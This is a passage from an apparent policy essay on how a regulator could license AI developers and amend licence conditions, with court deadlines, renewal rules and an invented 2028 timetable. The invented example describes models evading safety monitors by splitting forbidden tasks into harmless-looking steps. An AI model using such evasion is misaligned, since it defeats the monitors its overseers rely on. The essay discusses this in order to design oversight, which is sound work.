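The regulator would have to review its tests every three months, as Hassabis suggested for his standards body. It would run each one on the latest models and publish whether the test still distinguished safe models from dangerous ones. This duty would help prevent the neglect that left many of OSHA's standards out of date.

A regulator can ignore its duty to review tests, so the law should attach a consequence to a missed review. If the regulator hadn't reviewed a test for six months, passing it would no longer count as proof that a developer met the licence condition. The developer would have to supply other evidence, which would give the industry a reason to want reviews on time. This is somewhat unfair to developers, because the failure is the regulator's, but the alternative is to let them rely on a test that may no longer work.

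Each licence would last one year, and the holder could renew it only on the conditions in force at renewal. If the regulator and the holder disagreed, the licence would lapse instead of continuing under the old rule. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for AI legislation would require companies to have their charters to operate reapproved only every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

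Short licence terms can fail in the United States because a licence often continues past its end date. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), if a company applies for renewal in time, its licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire until the agency has decided on the application. *Effect of timely renewal application* (eCFR) applies a similar rule to nuclear licences.

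Water pollution permits last no more than five years, but the EPA's *NPDES Program Management and Oversight* explains that an old permit stays in force if the holder applied properly for renewal and the agency hasn't issued a new one. The Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) says that 54% of the state's permits had been extended this way as of October 2025 and might not reflect updated standards. Of the state's 310 permits for individual sites, 46 had expired at least 15 years earlier. One industrial site in Albany had been using an expired permit for 32 years.

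Oregon is worse than most states. The EPA put the national average at 22% in 2024, although Colorado's figure was 81%, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Many of Oregon's delays came from a shortage of staff time and some from new applications for data centres, so companies refusing new terms were not the main cause. But a company that liked its old terms could keep them during the delay by applying on time.

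An AI law could prevent this by expressly continuing a licence on the current conditions while its renewal is pending. It should also guarantee renewal to any developer that meets those conditions. Without that guarantee, officials could punish a company they disliked by ignoring its application.

### Emergency orders

Even a quick amendment takes weeks, which is too long if a model is about to cause a disaster. ARI would give emergency powers to senior officials in named offices, advised by technical staff. The officials could order a developer to stop building a model, using it internally or releasing it, require particular safeguards, or recall a model already in use.

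The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government had by then asked a court to extend it. In that case, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on a fast timetable, but it would lapse if the court hadn't ruled within a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and its decision could be appealed in the usual way.

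With so little time to get to court, officials would need most of their evidence before issuing the order. Some of it could come from the government's examiners, who would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that the existing standards didn't address.

ARI doesn't say how long the court would have. If the period is too short, a justified order could lapse because the judge was too busy to rule in time, but a long one would let officials restrict a company for weeks on their own judgment. Fourteen days would be a reasonable starting point, since that is the normal limit on a temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side.

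In American administrative law, "substantial evidence" usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person wouldn't. It is harder to show that the harm is imminent, because a laboratory test may prove that a safeguard is weak without showing that anyone will soon exploit the weakness.

An order also leaves the licence unchanged. If the same weakness affects every developer, the regulator should start amending the licence condition on the day it issues the order. Otherwise the order may expire with the old condition still in place.

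For dangers that are serious but not imminent, the regulator needs a procedure between an emergency order and an ordinary amendment. The FCC can give a station less than the usual 30 days' notice when "safety of life or property is involved". British energy law is a poor model because its only exception to the 56 days, in the *Electricity Act 1989*, concerns half-hourly electricity metering and requires the regulator to explain why the early start won't materially harm any licence holder. An urgent AI amendment could instead allow seven days for comments, seven for the decision and seven before the amendment takes effect. The appeal court might not have time to consider suspending the condition before it takes effect, but could do so afterwards.

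### An invented example

The companies, dates and test results in this example are invented. In early 2028 five developers hold licences for models that can work unattended on a computer. Each must run a monitor that stops at least 95% of forbidden actions in a standard test. On 1 March the safety institute reports that three developers' models can evade their monitors by splitting a forbidden task into small steps that look harmless. In a new test that includes this trick, those monitors stop only 60% of forbidden actions.

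The regulator wants every monitor to stop 95% in the new test, and its draft also requires a particular design of monitor. One developer, Alder, objects that the test is unrealistic and that this design would interrupt 4% of harmless jobs. Under the amendment procedure, the dispute goes like this:

- 15 March: the regulator publishes the draft and the test results.
- 12 April: comments close. Independent evaluators have checked Alder's claims and found that the test is sound but the design does interrupt too much harmless work.
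- 26 April: the regulator keeps the test and lets developers use any monitor that passes it. It explains why it changed the draft.
- 10 May: Alder appeals and asks the court to suspend the condition.
- 23 May: the court refuses the suspension, because Alder can keep selling its model with unattended work switched off.
- 24 May: the condition applies to new releases.
- 21 June: it applies to models already in use.
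- 22 September: the court rejects the appeal.

The old condition still applies to new releases for 84 days after the institute's report, and to models already in use for 112 days. Alder's objection improves the new condition but does not block it.

If every licence holder must consent and only Alder refuses, its refusal may keep the old condition in all five licences. Under Britain's former consent rule, in the *Electricity Act 1989*, the regulator could change a standard condition in one company's licence only if that company consented and the regulator thought the change wouldn't put any holder at an undue disadvantage against competitors. Four developers that had paid for better monitors could fairly say that Alder now had an advantage. Alder could still block the change under Britain's later 20% rule, since one developer out of five is exactly 20%.

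The regulator could ask another authority for a second opinion, which generally took 6 to 12 months in Britain. If the regulator doesn't ask for one, Alder can keep the old condition until its licence ends, which in this version is at the end of 2030.

Suppose the change goes to an industry ballot, in which the five developers vote and two thirds must approve. Drafting takes until mid-June and the vote is on 30 June. If only Alder votes against the change, it passes by four votes to one, the regulator approves the result 45 days later, and the condition takes effect 28 days after that. If Alder persuades one other developer, the vote is three to two, short of two thirds, and the change fails. After a second ballot fails in September, the industry body's board sends the draft to the regulator anyway on 31 October, as NERC's board can.

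| Procedure | New condition applies to Alder's new releases | Days after the institute's report |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment, urgent version | 5 April 2028 | 35 |
| Amendment, ordinary version | 24 May 2028 | 84 |
| Amendment, if the court suspends it during the appeal | 22 September 2028 | 205 |
| Industry ballot, Alder alone against | 11 September 2028 | 194 |
| Industry ballot, two developers against | 12 January 2029 | 317 |
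| Consent, one-year licence ending in December | 1 January 2029 | 306 |
| Consent, second opinion goes against Alder | 23 November 2028 to 24 May 2029 | 267 to 449 |
| Consent, licence lasts until the end of 2030 | 1 January 2031 | 1,036 |

If amendments require the holder's consent, the length of the licence matters a great deal. With a one-year licence, Alder's veto lasts about ten months, provided the old terms don't continue during renewal. Under the amendment procedure, a suspension matters nearly as much, because the change then takes longer than it would under a ballot that only Alder opposes.

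These results also depend on the regulator acting very quickly. The example allows 42 days from draft to decision, but the Interior Department usually took more than 200 after 1976. If the AI regulator took 200 days, the old condition would last for 242 days, longer than under the ballot in which Alder stands alone. Removing the veto won't achieve much unless the law also sets deadlines and the agency can meet them. The FDA's timetable for drug warnings suggests that lawmakers can reasonably ask for quick decisions on narrow questions.

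The example assumes that the regulator is broadly right. If the new condition were a mistake, Alder's veto would have prevented it. Under the amendment procedure, the mistake would last 121 days, from 24 May until the court ruled on 22 September.

### Models the regulator can't easily fix

An amendment has to cover models already in use, or a developer could avoid it by continuing to sell an old model. Restricting a model in use can hurt customers who have built products on it, as Legion found when it lost access to Fable. The regulator can reduce the harm by restricting one dangerous function instead of the whole model. Anthropic would reserve restrictions on deployed models for extreme cases. That makes sense when the regulator wants to withdraw a model, but it seems too narrow when the regulator wants to require a better monitor.

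Developers based abroad are harder to supervise. If they need a licence to sell in the regulator's market, the regulator can make them appoint a local representative and accept inspections. But it can't enter a data centre in another country without help from that country's government. Two governments could save work by agreeing to accept each other's tests. But if they also had to agree on every revision, each would have a veto, and a developer could block a revision by persuading just one of them.

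Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, and the developer can't then recall the copies or make users install a new monitor. In the example, a model on Alder's servers would have a better monitor within 112 days, but a downloaded copy that people used for three years could keep the weakness almost ten times as long.

For open models, the regulator has to rely mainly on the decision before release. It should test them with their safeguards removed, since users can remove them, and leave a margin for undiscovered weaknesses. Supporters of open models will object that this could keep the most capable ones from ever being released. Keeping them unreleased would also hamper the amendment procedure, because outside researchers can study an open model without the developer's permission, and some of their findings would lead to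 better standards.

### Staff and access

The timetable is unrealistic without enough skilled staff. Oregon's environment department delayed 60 permits in 2025, citing workload, a retirement and staff who needed training, among other reasons. ARI proposes a permanent team of examiners for each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Even if private verifiers later did most of the compliance checks, the government would always do some itself to keep its staff skilled. ARI would also restrict moves between the examiners and the companies they examine.

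Licence fees set by law could pay for this, as charter fees would pay for the new authority in Jayapal's framework.

The examiners would also need to see the models. A licence could make this access compulsory and extend it to models the company uses only internally. Developers may accept much of this, since Anthropic's own plan would give outside evaluators access to its most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. But access may not be enough. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

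### What each side would still object to

Opponents of any veto would say the procedure is still too generous to developers. In the example, the regulator knows on 1 March that models can evade their monitors, yet developers can release new models under the old condition until 24 May. These opponents might prefer ARI's rule of halting work during a dispute. That rule is safer if the regulator is right, but it lets an official stop a product for months by raising a doubt.

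Supporters of required consent would say that a developer doesn't really agree to a power to amend its licence if it can't do business without accepting that power. They would also dislike one-year licences, because a data centre takes much longer than a year to pay for itself. Guaranteed renewal helps, but only if the developer can afford to meet the new conditions. The procedure doesn't give investors certainty about what those conditions will be.

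People who favor industry authorship would doubt that a regulator can write a good test in two weeks, or that engineers can find its faults in 28 days. These doubts are reasonable, and the regulator would probably have to develop new tests continually with outside experts instead of waiting for an old one to fail. The ballot also did fairly well in the example when only one developer objected. But a second objector added four months, and the change would have failed if the board hadn't been able to override the vote.

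Supporters of a right of appeal get most of what they want, but some would ask for more than 10 working days to prepare a case. A small developer might struggle to meet that deadline, as might a consumer group that thought the new condition was too weak. The law could give them 20 days and still let the condition take effect on time, as long as requests to suspend it, but not the appeals themselves, were due within the first 10.
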